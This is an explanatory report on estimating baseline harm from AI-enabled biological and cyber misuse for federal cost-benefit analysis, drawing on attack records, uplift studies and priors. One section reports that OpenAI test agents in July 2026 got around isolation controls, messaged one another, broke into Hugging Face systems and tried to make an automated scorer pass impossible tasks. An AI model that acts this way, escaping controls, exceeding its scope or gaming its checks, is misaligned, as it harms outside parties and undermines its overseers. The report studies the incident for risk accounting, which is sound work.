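# Estimating baselines for AI-enabled biological and cyber catastrophe from attack records and uplift studies

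## What a misuse baseline is and how it is calculated

A misuse baseline is an estimate of the harm that people with access to AI would deliberately cause each year if the government did not adopt a proposed rule. It covers cases where someone wants to do damage and uses an AI system to help. It excludes misalignment risk, which is the expected harm from an AI system pursuing ends that neither its developer nor its user intended. For biological and cyber attacks, analysts can calculate the baseline from records of how often such attacks happened before AI was useful to attackers and studies of how much AI now helps them.

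In the United States, a federal agency that wanted to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would have to weigh the rule's costs against the harm it prevents. To estimate the harm prevented, the agency would first need a baseline estimate of how much harm would occur without the rule.

### The world without the rule

Agencies do that weighing in a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out a rule's expected costs and benefits, in dollars where possible. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal to exempt tax and transfer rules, traces the White House's demand for formal cost-benefit analysis to the early 1980s. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required agencies to assess the effects of their major regulations, with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) overseeing the work (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*).

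The duty applies to "economically significant" rules, which include those with an effect of $100 million or more in any single year. According to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a question-and-answer guide on the Department of Transportation's website, $100 million in benefits, costs or transfers alone is enough. An AI rule that cost companies very little could therefore still need a full analysis if the agency expected it to prevent enough harm.

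Under Circular A-4, OMB's manual for these documents, an agency compares a forecast of the world with the rule to a forecast of the world without it, rather than comparing this year with next year. Suppose AI developers were going to tighten their safeguards next year whatever the government did, and the rule took effect that same year. Attack losses would fall, and an agency that compared losses before and after the rule would attribute to the rule a fall that it did not cause.

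The Circular's own history is a little untidy. OMB replaced the 2003 text in November 2023 and went back to it fifteen months later. By the account in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 edition applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from 1 January 2025, so it had barely come into full effect when President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on 31 January 2025. In section 6(b) of that order, which the Federal Register carried as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), he directed the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in February, according to both that comparison and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). (Robinson gives January, the month of the order.)

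Two later memoranda affect how agencies use the 2003 text, but neither replaces it. Order 14192 also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, which Clark (2025) wrote as acting head of the OMB office that reviews rules, agencies must still weigh benefits as well as costs, and for the most part should still take their baselines from A-4. A rule can be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement on national-security grounds, but only if, among other conditions, its benefit-cost analysis shows improved security as the primary direct benefit. For an AI rule, that showing would also depend on the misuse estimate. In October 2025 OMB reduced the analysis required for deregulatory actions, which agencies may now presume to be free of "substantive analytic requirements", as the Eno Center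 for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* explains. A new restriction on frontier AI would not be a deregulatory action, so the 2003 Circular governs it.

The choice of edition hardly matters for a misuse baseline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with the draft revision and found that both recommend a "no-action" baseline. Both also encourage agencies to forecast changes in the market, outside factors that affect costs and benefits, other regulations, and compliance with existing rules. For AI, that means projecting how capable the models will become and which safeguards will exist without the proposed action, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and the screening of DNA orders.

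According to Clark, when an agency writes a rule to implement a new statute, its primary analysis should start from the world before the statute. The agency may add a second, post-statute baseline for the parts of the rule where it has discretion. If Congress ordered an agency to license frontier models, for example, the main misuse baseline would describe the world before Congress acted.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

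People who model AI risk use "baseline" differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure developed at SaferAI. It defines "baseline risk" as the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and "marginal risk" as the risk that large language models add. This baseline is sensible for measuring the effect of AI but wrong for a federal rule, because AI will still exist whether or not the agency acts.

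The *pre-AI rate* is how often a type of attack occurred, or would occur, without meaningful help from AI. The *misuse baseline* is the expected annual harm from misuse with AI and existing safeguards in place but without the proposed rule. A regulator needs the misuse baseline, which is calculated partly from the pre-AI rate.

The words "or would occur" in the first definition matter because attack records may not reflect the current rate of misuse without AI. Targets and defences change, so an old record needs adjusting to represent the present. In a recent record, some of the attacks already involved AI. Murray and colleagues chose cyber offence as their first test case partly because AI was already raising the risk there. If an analyst took last year's cyber losses as the pre-AI rate and multiplied them by an estimate of AI's effect, they would count part of that effect twice.

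### The formula

Murray and colleagues model each attack scenario with four factors. An analyst multiplies them together and then adds up the scenarios:

Expected annual harm = Σ (actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success)

Here Σ means "sum over all attack scenarios", where a scenario is a combination of attacker, target and method. The result is the expected annual loss, which is the average yearly harm with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It is not a forecast for any given year. For example, a scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people adds a thousand expected deaths a year, although in almost every year it kills nobody.

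Splitting the total into scenarios avoids underestimating it. Capable groups tend to succeed more often and to do more damage when they succeed, so multiplying the average success rate of all attackers by their average damage gives too low a total. However, there can be many scenarios to estimate. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in their taxonomies for cyberattacks, which they narrow to a small representative set based on past incidents, plausibility and how AI might help. The sum then excludes the scenarios they left out, unless someone scales it up to account for them.

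An analyst runs the formula twice, once with values for a world without AI and once with values for a world with AI and the existing safeguards. The difference between the two sets of values is *uplift*, the change AI causes in an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach, compared with other available tools. The comparison includes other tools because an attacker without a chatbot can still use a search engine and a library.

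AI uplift can increase any of the four factors. AI may draw in people who previously lacked the skill to try, which raises the number of actors. It may also let each actor work faster and so make more attempts. Murray and colleagues treat the number of actors and the attempts per actor separately because the incentive to attack and the speed of attacking can change independently. AI may help with steps where attackers used to fail, which raises the chance of success, although some defences will keep working however good the model is. It may also increase the damage from a successful attack, and Murray and colleagues give the example of a larger ransom.

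Most attacks need several steps to go right, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A hypothetical attack with four steps, each of which works half the time, succeeds in about 6% of attempts. If AI raises the chance of success at one step to 75%, the overall chance rises to roughly 9%. If AI raises all four steps to 75%, it rises to about 32%. A study that tests only one step could therefore find a large effect and still leave the overall chance almost anywhere between 9% and 32%.

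Some attacks may be possible only with AI. Their baseline without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The analyst instead has to add a new scenario to the sum, with few or no past attacks to base the estimate on.

An uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without AI assistance, gives the most direct evidence on the chance of success and on speed, but much less on how many people would try. Murray and colleagues rank uplift studies and red-teaming among the most comprehensive evidence available, but find them expensive and quickly out of date because each one tests particular models. They mostly use benchmarks instead, and ask experts what a given score would imply for each factor. Expert judgment is needed in some form because a capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do and does not by itself measure harm.

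### An invented example

The numbers below are made up and describe no real attack. They follow one scenario through three worlds.

| | Without AI | With AI and existing safeguards | With the proposed rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harm per success | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
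| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |

In this example, 100 actors without AI make 200 attempts a year, two attempts succeed, and the expected harm is $100 million a year. AI brings in 20 more actors, lets every actor make attempts faster, and doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds. This raises the expected harm to $300 million a year, which is the misuse baseline. The rule keeps out the extra actors and removes the extra speed, but it doesn't reduce the chance of success. Expected harm falls to $200 million a year, so the rule's benefit is $100 million a year before subtracting its costs.

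AI causes $200 million of harm here, the difference between the first two worlds. The other $100 million in the baseline would have happened without AI. The rule removes half of the increase caused by AI, so its benefit is $100 million. An analyst who mistakenly applied that half to the whole baseline would claim $150 million. An analyst who used the pre-AI rate as the baseline would compare $100 million without AI to $200 million with the rule, and wrongly conclude that the rule causes $100 million of harm a year.

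In this example, a study that measured only the doubled chance of success would predict annual harm of $200 million and miss half of AI's effect. The other half comes from more people trying more often, and from those extra attempts also being more likely to succeed.

The difference between two estimates can be more uncertain than either estimate. Suppose the analyst believed only that the pre-AI figure lay between $50 million and $200 million, and the misuse baseline between $150 million and $600 million. If the two errors were unrelated, AI's contribution could be anything from minus $50 million to $550 million. In practice, the two estimates share many errors. If the true harm per success is $25 million, both totals and the gap between them halve, but the gap keeps the same sign. This is a good reason to estimate uplift as a multiplier on the pre-AI figures instead of estimating two totals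 separately. In the example, the multipliers are 1.2 for actors, 1.25 for attempts and 2 for success. Their product is 3, so AI's contribution is $100 million × (3 − 1), or $200 million.

Published estimates have the same structure. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers a case in which AI substantially increases the share of science undergraduates able to complete a difficult biological task, and a second study of operational risk also gives significant results. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. AI accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the 0.6%, so a rule that completely undid AI's effect would still leave an annual probability of 0.1%.

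### Whether the numbers can withstand scrutiny

An agency could instead start from a single estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by any route, such as one from a survey of researchers. A critic can reject such an estimate but has trouble correcting it. With the misuse formula, a critic who thinks 120 actors is too many can argue for 60, which visibly halves the total. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of checking. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of incident data.

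Breaking an estimate into parts can multiply errors. If each of the four factors is double its true value, the product is sixteen times too high, even though no single factor looks implausible. Murray and colleagues also concede that a finer breakdown will miss some routes to harm that an expert estimating the overall risk directly would have allowed for, and that experts may each picture a different attack while estimating its parts. To account for uncertainty, they ask experts to give a range for each factor and sample repeatedly from those ranges to get a distribution of outcomes. This includes the experts' uncertainty in the result, but it cannot correct a mistake they share.

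Real outcomes offer only a limited check so far, because there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound. It is still unclear whether attack records and uplift studies can be used to estimate the factors precisely enough for a misuse baseline to withstand scrutiny better than an overall catastrophe probability would.

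## Separating misuse from misalignment

Analysts can base a misuse estimate on past attacks and uplift studies, but they have nothing comparable for catastrophic misalignment. No AI system has yet caused mass deaths by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Uplift studies don't apply, because they measure how much AI helps a human attacker, and a misaligned AI acts without one. The rate of attacks before AI doesn't help either, because misaligned AI could not have caused any of them.

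The closest thing to an official classification is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report divides risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. Misalignment falls under malfunctions, mostly in the discussion of "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Malfunctions also include unreliability, such as flawed code, so "everything that isn't misuse" is a wider category than misalignment. Bengio and colleagues say that their groups can overlap, which is fine for a survey of risks, but an analyst adding up losses has to put each event in exactly one category.

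The evidence for misuse and misalignment also differs. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some present harms, including those from AI-generated media, while work on future capabilities relies more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also lists misuse among the risks already more pronounced in actual incidents. Bengio and colleagues say that detailed threat modelling and estimates of uncertainty are among the things still missing for loss of control. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well, but tested it mostly on cyber offence.

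*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a 1.68% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, plus or minus 1.25 percentage points. It combines estimates from AI experts and other forecasters in a network of linked probabilities. The arithmetic is careful, but there is no record of past catastrophes to check the inputs against, even for an error as large as a factor of ten.

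### A test for sorting cases

Most cases can be classified by asking who intended the harm and whether it would have occurred without a malicious user. If a person intended the harm and it would not have occurred without them, the event is misuse. If nobody intended the harm and it did not require a malicious user, the event is misalignment when the AI system was pursuing an unintended goal, and an ordinary error when the system made a mistake.

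In 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had used its Claude models for espionage. This case is easy to classify as misuse because people decided to spy, and the campaign would not have happened without them. How much of the hacking the AI did by itself doesn't affect the classification, although it matters a lot for estimating uplift.

In an invented case that is harder to classify, a criminal tells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to lock one company's files for ransom. The agent also spreads to the company's suppliers, which the criminal neither asked for nor wanted. The company loses $5 million and the suppliers lose $45 million. The criminal intended only the $5 million loss, but none of the losses would have occurred without the criminal's instruction.

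A misuse baseline should count this event as misuse because it required a malicious user, and a safeguard that stopped the criminal would have prevented the whole $50 million loss. The analyst records one misuse event costing $50 million and notes that $45 million of it came from the agent exceeding its instructions. The note is worth keeping because a rule that only made agents follow their instructions would have prevented the $45 million loss but not the original crime.

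Bengio and colleagues raise a different mixed case, in which someone deliberately directs an AI system to undermine human control. If that person wants to do damage, this is misuse, even if the outcome looks like the loss of control that people worry about from misaligned AI. But they also mention people who might remove restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons, perhaps after growing attached to the systems. Such a person intends the loss of control but no harm, so it is unclear how to classify the case under the test. The analyst has to pick a category and apply that choice in both estimates.

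### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran many copies as agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and with controls meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got around those controls. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

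OpenAI also let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass their work anyway.

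The two reports differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. In July, before either report came out, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's post-mortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

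The sorting test is based on people's intentions, so it does not depend on which account is right. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But OpenAI, which was both developer and user, did not intend an attack on Hugging Face, and there was no malicious user, so the break-in counts as misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

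The lack of a human attacker doesn't clear the people involved of blame for serious failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late June, for example, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to one of these tests, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

Outsiders were limited in what they could check. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI chose the period they examined, and it could remove non-public information from their text. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The exact counts may be somewhat off, but the category would be the same with 500 attacking agents as with 700.

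The incident was far less severe than the catastrophes that make misalignment hard to estimate. It doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because OpenAI was able to shut the agents down. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended before December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The break-in is a real case of misaligned agents attacking another company, but analysts can learn little from one case about how often such attacks will happen or how bad they could get.

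A misuse baseline would leave the incident out, but a database of cyber losses might well include it, because to the victim it looked like any other intrusion. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data had been affected. It did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July. Anyone entering the case in a database during those four days would have had to list the attacker as unknown.

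### Adding the two estimates

Suppose an agency estimates the misuse baseline at $300 million a year from a database of cyber losses, and misalignment losses at $50 million a year from a separate study of AI incidents. If both sources include the same $30 million in losses from AI agents with no human attacker, adding the figures gives $350 million when the true total is $320 million. The analyst has to sort the events first, which moves the $30 million out of the misuse figure and leaves $270 million of misuse and $50 million of misalignment.

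If the analyst also mistook the database for the pre-AI rate and applied an uplift of three, the misplaced $30 million would become $90 million.

Once each event has one category, the analyst can add the expected losses from misuse and misalignment. This works even if the two risks are closely connected, because the average of a total is always the sum of the averages.

Probabilities need more care, since both kinds of catastrophe could happen in the same year. Take a catastrophe to be an event that costs at least $10 billion. If *p* is the chance of a misuse catastrophe in a given year and *q* is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

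1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Each bracket is the chance of avoiding one kind of catastrophe. The product of the two is the chance of avoiding both only if the risks are independent, meaning that knowing one catastrophe had occurred would not change the chance of the other.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to doubt this. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like these. The ability that let the agents break into a company without being asked would also be useful to a criminal. If next year's models are much better at hacking, the risks of misuse and misalignment both go up, and if progress stalls, both may stay low.

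An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems become able to carry out enormous intrusions unaided. If they do, each kind of catastrophe independently has a 50% chance of happening that year. If they don't, neither can happen. Each kind then has a 5% chance overall, and an analyst given only those two figures might put them straight into the formula.

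| | Assuming independence | Allowing for the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 9.75% | 7.5% |
| Chance of both in the same year | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The right-hand column comes from applying the formula separately to each possible future. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 75% if AI gains the ability and zero if it doesn't. Weighting these by the probability of each future, 10% and 90%, gives 7.5%. Assuming independence made the chance of at least one catastrophe somewhat too high, but it made the chance of both ten times too low. An agency planning for the worst years would care more about the second error, since the same people might have to respond to both disasters at once.

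*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* warns against this kind of mistake within a misalignment estimate. Its example is the incentive to build very advanced AI, which affects both whether anyone builds it and whether they then deploy it. It adds that a shared cause can make one outcome more likely and another less likely. Keeping powerful models in-house could have this effect. It would make them harder for criminals to use, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If companies kept such models in-house for longer and tested them with fewer safeguards, misuse risk might fall while misalignment risk rose.

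### What the misuse estimate leaves out

A misuse baseline excludes harm from misaligned agents and ordinary errors, as well as systemic harms. If an agency estimates misuse harm at $300 million a year, with a credible range, and notes only that misalignment is hard to quantify, many readers will conclude that AI is expected to cause $300 million of harm a year. The omitted harm could easily be larger. Analysts have the best evidence about harms that have already happened, which may not be the worst ones. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as having an uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity.

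The agency needs to know how much harm its rule would prevent, not how much harm AI will cause. A rule that makes AI companies check who their customers are before giving them access to advanced hacking tools might stop some criminals, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If misalignment losses are the same with and without the rule, they cancel out when the agency subtracts one total from the other. The agency can then work out the rule's benefit from a misuse estimate alone, as long as it makes clear that the estimate isn't the total risk from AI.

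This works less well for a rule that would reduce both risks. OpenAI says the filters it uses to block dangerous cyber requests from customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. It also reran the hacking tests with the instructions and software setup its customers get, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the incident. If they hold up, a rule requiring similar protections during internal testing could prevent some misalignment losses as well as some misuse, such as misuse by insiders. A misuse estimate would then be a lower bound on the rule's benefit, provided the rule didn't make misalignment worse in some other way.

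## How often biological attacks have happened

A baseline for biological misuse starts with the rate of attacks before AI. In public records, that rate ranges from nearly four cases a year to one in a century, depending on what counts as a case. The records contain no example of a terrorist causing an epidemic, the outcome that could account for most of the expected deaths.

### What each record counts

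Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, investigated 269 allegations that terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent. His February 2001 revision covers the whole twentieth century. Terrorists, whom he defines by their political, religious or other ideological motives, account for 54 of the allegations, and he could confirm 27 of those. The group obtained an agent in eight of the confirmed cases. Five groups used one or tried to, and only one of the five is known to have harmed anybody, in an attack that killed no one.

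*From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. This count appears to come from a search of the Global Terrorism Database by Tin and colleagues (2022). The database, run by START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, begins in 1970 and covers threatened or actual violence by non-state actors in pursuit of political, economic, religious or social goals. GovAI warns that it may leave out plots that police foiled or that the plotters gave up.

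START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database includes plots as well as attacks. An event must be intentional, involve violence or a plan or threat of it, and be the work of someone outside state control. The database excludes purely criminal events, according to *A Descriptive Analysis* (Tin, Cheng, Shin and colleagues, 2023). *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which about 22% involved a biological agent. About half of those involved a toxin, a poison made by a living thing, which cannot spread from person to person. Only 28 of the biological events were attacks or attempted attacks, and all of those since 2011 used a toxin.

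Dividing each count by its number of years gives very different rates:

| Record | What it counts | Cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN database, 1990–2024 | All biological events, including plots | about 132 | 3.8 |
| Carus, 1990s only | Confirmed terrorist cases, including threats and hoaxes | 19 | 1.9 |
| CBRN database, 1990–2024 | Biological attacks and attempted attacks | 28 | 0.8 |
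| *From pandemics to preparedness*, 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 33 | 0.7 |
| Carus, 1900–2000 | Confirmed terrorist cases, including threats and hoaxes | 27 | 0.3 |
| Carus, 1900–2000 | Groups that obtained an agent | 8 | 0.08 |
| Carus, 1900–2000 | Groups that used an agent or tried to | 5 | 0.05 |
| Carus, 1900–2000 | Groups known to have harmed people | 1 | 0.01 |

Some of this spread comes from counting different units. Carus treats a group's whole campaign as one case, while the CBRN database lists events separately, so a group that tried repeatedly counts for more in the database. The choice of years also contributes to the spread. Nineteen of Carus's 27 confirmed terrorist cases fall in the 1990s, which he took as a sign of growing interest. It may also reflect better record-keeping, because by his account nobody had tried to list all such incidents in the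 open literature until 1995.

A misuse baseline covers anyone who sets out to do damage, so excluding criminals leaves a gap. Carus confirmed 16 criminal cases in which someone obtained and used an agent, three times the number for terrorists. Most of the criminals he studied had narrow aims such as murder or extortion, so they add more to the count of attacks than to the chance of a catastrophe.

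### Three cases

The Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, carried out the only harmful terrorist attack on Carus's list. In 1984, hoping to stop local people from voting in a coming election, they gave an estimated 751 people food poisoning and put about 45 in hospital.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill many people as part of a plan to seize control of the country. Its members included trained scientists, and GovAI estimates that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of at least $500 million. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known casualties. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people, used a chemical weapon.

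The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made at least a dozen others ill. The suspected sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who may have wanted political support for his vaccine programme. He would have needed far less money than Aum Shinrikyo, because he already had the expertise.

The group with the most money and the deadliest aims did the least biological harm. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an attacker's resources alone are a poor basis for estimating the chance of success.

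### Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic

GovAI defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist or criminal has ever caused one. But *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a Japanese attack on China during the Second World War that led to a regional outbreak and an estimated 30,000 deaths. An analyst counting deliberate epidemics would therefore get zero only by excluding states or starting after the war.

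A count of zero still limits how high the rate is likely to be. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If *p* were 10%, that chance would be about half a percent, so a rate that high is hard to believe. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no epidemics falls to 5%, which here is 5.8%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of event-free years, which gives 6%.

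By this rule, a rate above 6% would probably have produced an epidemic by now. The rule doesn't give a best estimate, and a true rate of one in a million would also fit the record.

To get a best estimate, an analyst can start with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about *p* before seeing the data, and update it. The Jeffreys prior is a common default for people who don't want to assume much about *p*. Statisticians like it partly because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with a probability or another measure of it, such as the odds. Here it has the same effect as adding half an event and one year to the record, so the average estimate is 0.5 ÷ 51, or about 1% a year. The updated distribution is lopsided, with half of it below about 0.45%.

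The choice of years affects both methods:

| Record | Rule-of-three upper bound | Average with a Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, no epidemics | 15% | 2.4% |
| 50 years, no epidemics | 6% | 1.0% |
| 100 years, no epidemics | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 years, counting the Japanese attack | does not apply | 1.5% |

A longer period gives a tighter estimate, but terrorists in the 1930s could not have built a virus, so the lack of attacks then is weak evidence about the risk today. A shorter period better reflects present conditions but leaves the estimate highly uncertain.

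The prior matters at least as much. A uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from zero to one as equally likely, doubles the 50-year average to about 1.9%. For a sceptic whose prior is worth one event in 1,000 years, fifty years without an event lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.095%. That is about a tenth of the 1% estimate from the same data.

Waiting for more data would not settle the argument soon. GovAI's central estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group are 0.15% at present and 1.05% if AI gave substantial laboratory and planning help. (The 0.1% and 0.6% quoted earlier are its reviewers' medians.) The chance of ten more years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower rate by only about 1.09 to 1, so someone who began with even odds would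 end up 52% confident in it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher rate by 7 to 1, but regulators can hardly plan to wait for one to learn which rate is right.

### Attackers who might have chosen an epidemic

Because the direct record of attacks is so limited, GovAI looks for people whose behaviour suggests they would have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. It counts someone as serious only if they would put in at least a month of sustained effort.

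GovAI's estimate starts with 48 cases from the CBRN database in which individuals pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Removing the toxin cases leaves 13, and about half of the people whose education is known had a degree. Applying that share to the 13 cases and dividing by roughly 21 million science graduates over 30 years gives about one case per 100 million graduates per year. Rose Hadshar, whom GovAI credits with building its case list, separately reviewed which groups since 1970 would have pursued pandemic agents had the technology been available. She arrived at about 2.5 cases, or one per 450 million graduates per year.

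These people at least showed an interest in mass-casualty weapons, but we can only guess whether they would have chosen a contagious one. According to GovAI, al-Qaeda and Islamic State, both among Hadshar's possible cases, directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread, and an epidemic could have killed their own supporters. Aum Shinrikyo, her only strong case, is GovAI's example of a group too large for its model, which covers attackers working alone or in groups of up to five. Hadshar's list is therefore better evidence about organisations than about the individuals and small groups in the model.

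GovAI also compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence. Commercial pilots have attempted murder-suicide six times since 1970, roughly once per three million pilot-years. The comparison is useful because pilots already have the means to kill hundreds of people, so the rate reflects intent more than skill. However, crashing an aircraft takes far less sustained effort than building a weapon. The United States has one mass shooting per 12 million adults per year, or one per 66 million if only public shootings count. These attacks need little skill, and the killer usually chooses the place and the victims. GovAI judges epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than either kind of violence. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about the same quantity GovAI wants to estimate.

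GovAI's preferred comparison is with plots to assassinate the American president, but its figures conflict. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix calculates one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, from 32 post-war plots and an average of 175 million adults. The appendix is correct on those inputs, because 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is about 14 billion person-years. The main text's figure is therefore about 40 times too high. The corrected figure is close to Hadshar's and about a twelfth of the intent rate that GovAI later uses for science graduates.

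The two lower figures agree, which is mildly reassuring, but there is no strong reason to expect presidential assassins and would-be mass poisoners to be equally common. GovAI also surveyed experts and forecasters, and some of their answers implied that one person in a thousand would attempt to cause an epidemic in a single year. GovAI sensibly gave the survey less weight.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

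Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead estimate the frequency of large attacks by extrapolating from small ones. They assume one incident a year, based partly on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. They also assume that deaths follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack less likely by a constant factor. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism put that factor at about three, so the chance that an attack kills more than *N* people is roughly 1 ÷ √*N*.

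On this curve, 1% of attacks would kill at least 10,000 people, so the annual chance of such an attack is 1% if there is one attack a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the curve to five billion deaths as part of an estimate of the risk of human extinction. They call the method naive and claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy.

The low end of the same curve can be tested against the attack record. The curve predicts that one attack in ten kills more than 100 people, so at one attack a year there should have been about five such attacks in 50 years, but there have been none. If the curve and the attack rate were both right, the chance of seeing none would be about half a percent.

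The main problem is probably the starting rate. The curve describes attacks that kill at least one person, but the 42 incidents include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Starting from one fatal attack in 43 years lowers the annual chance of 10,000 deaths from 1% to about 0.02%, though a rate based on a single case is very uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also use Aum's chemical attack as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, but most of those people were injured rather than killed.

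Even with a better starting rate, the extrapolation would be from small attacks to epidemics, which are a different kind of event. Contaminated food and anthrax letters harm the people who come into contact with them, while an epidemic grows as infected people infect others. Records of small attacks can help estimate how often people attempt biological attacks, but the size of an epidemic depends on the disease and the response to it.

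### Plots that nobody recorded

All these methods count only what became public. For ricin, a toxin, GovAI finds about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. But some of the experts it interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intend to use ricin, which is more than 30 times the rate of public incidents.

The experts' figure is hard to check, but the public count, which comes from a Wikipedia list, is almost certainly too low. START has also built a small database of purely criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Going by Binder's percentages, about 20 of them involved ricin. If the United States had the same share of the ricin cases as of the whole database, about 12 happened there. That would be around one a year, still far short of ten.

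The records probably miss some cases. According to a federal assessment quoted by GovAI, state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots that they stop. Publication can also take years. The first official account of the Rajneeshees' 1984 attack appeared in 1997. Reporting also varies between countries. Of China's 24 entries in the CBRN database, 22 come from a single year, when the government reported a series of events by one group. Binder suspects that the United States dominates START's records of individual attackers mainly because its courts are more open.

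Abandoned plots are especially easy to miss. Binder identifies 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the plotters switched to conventional weapons. Some bombers may have first considered a biological weapon without anyone finding out.

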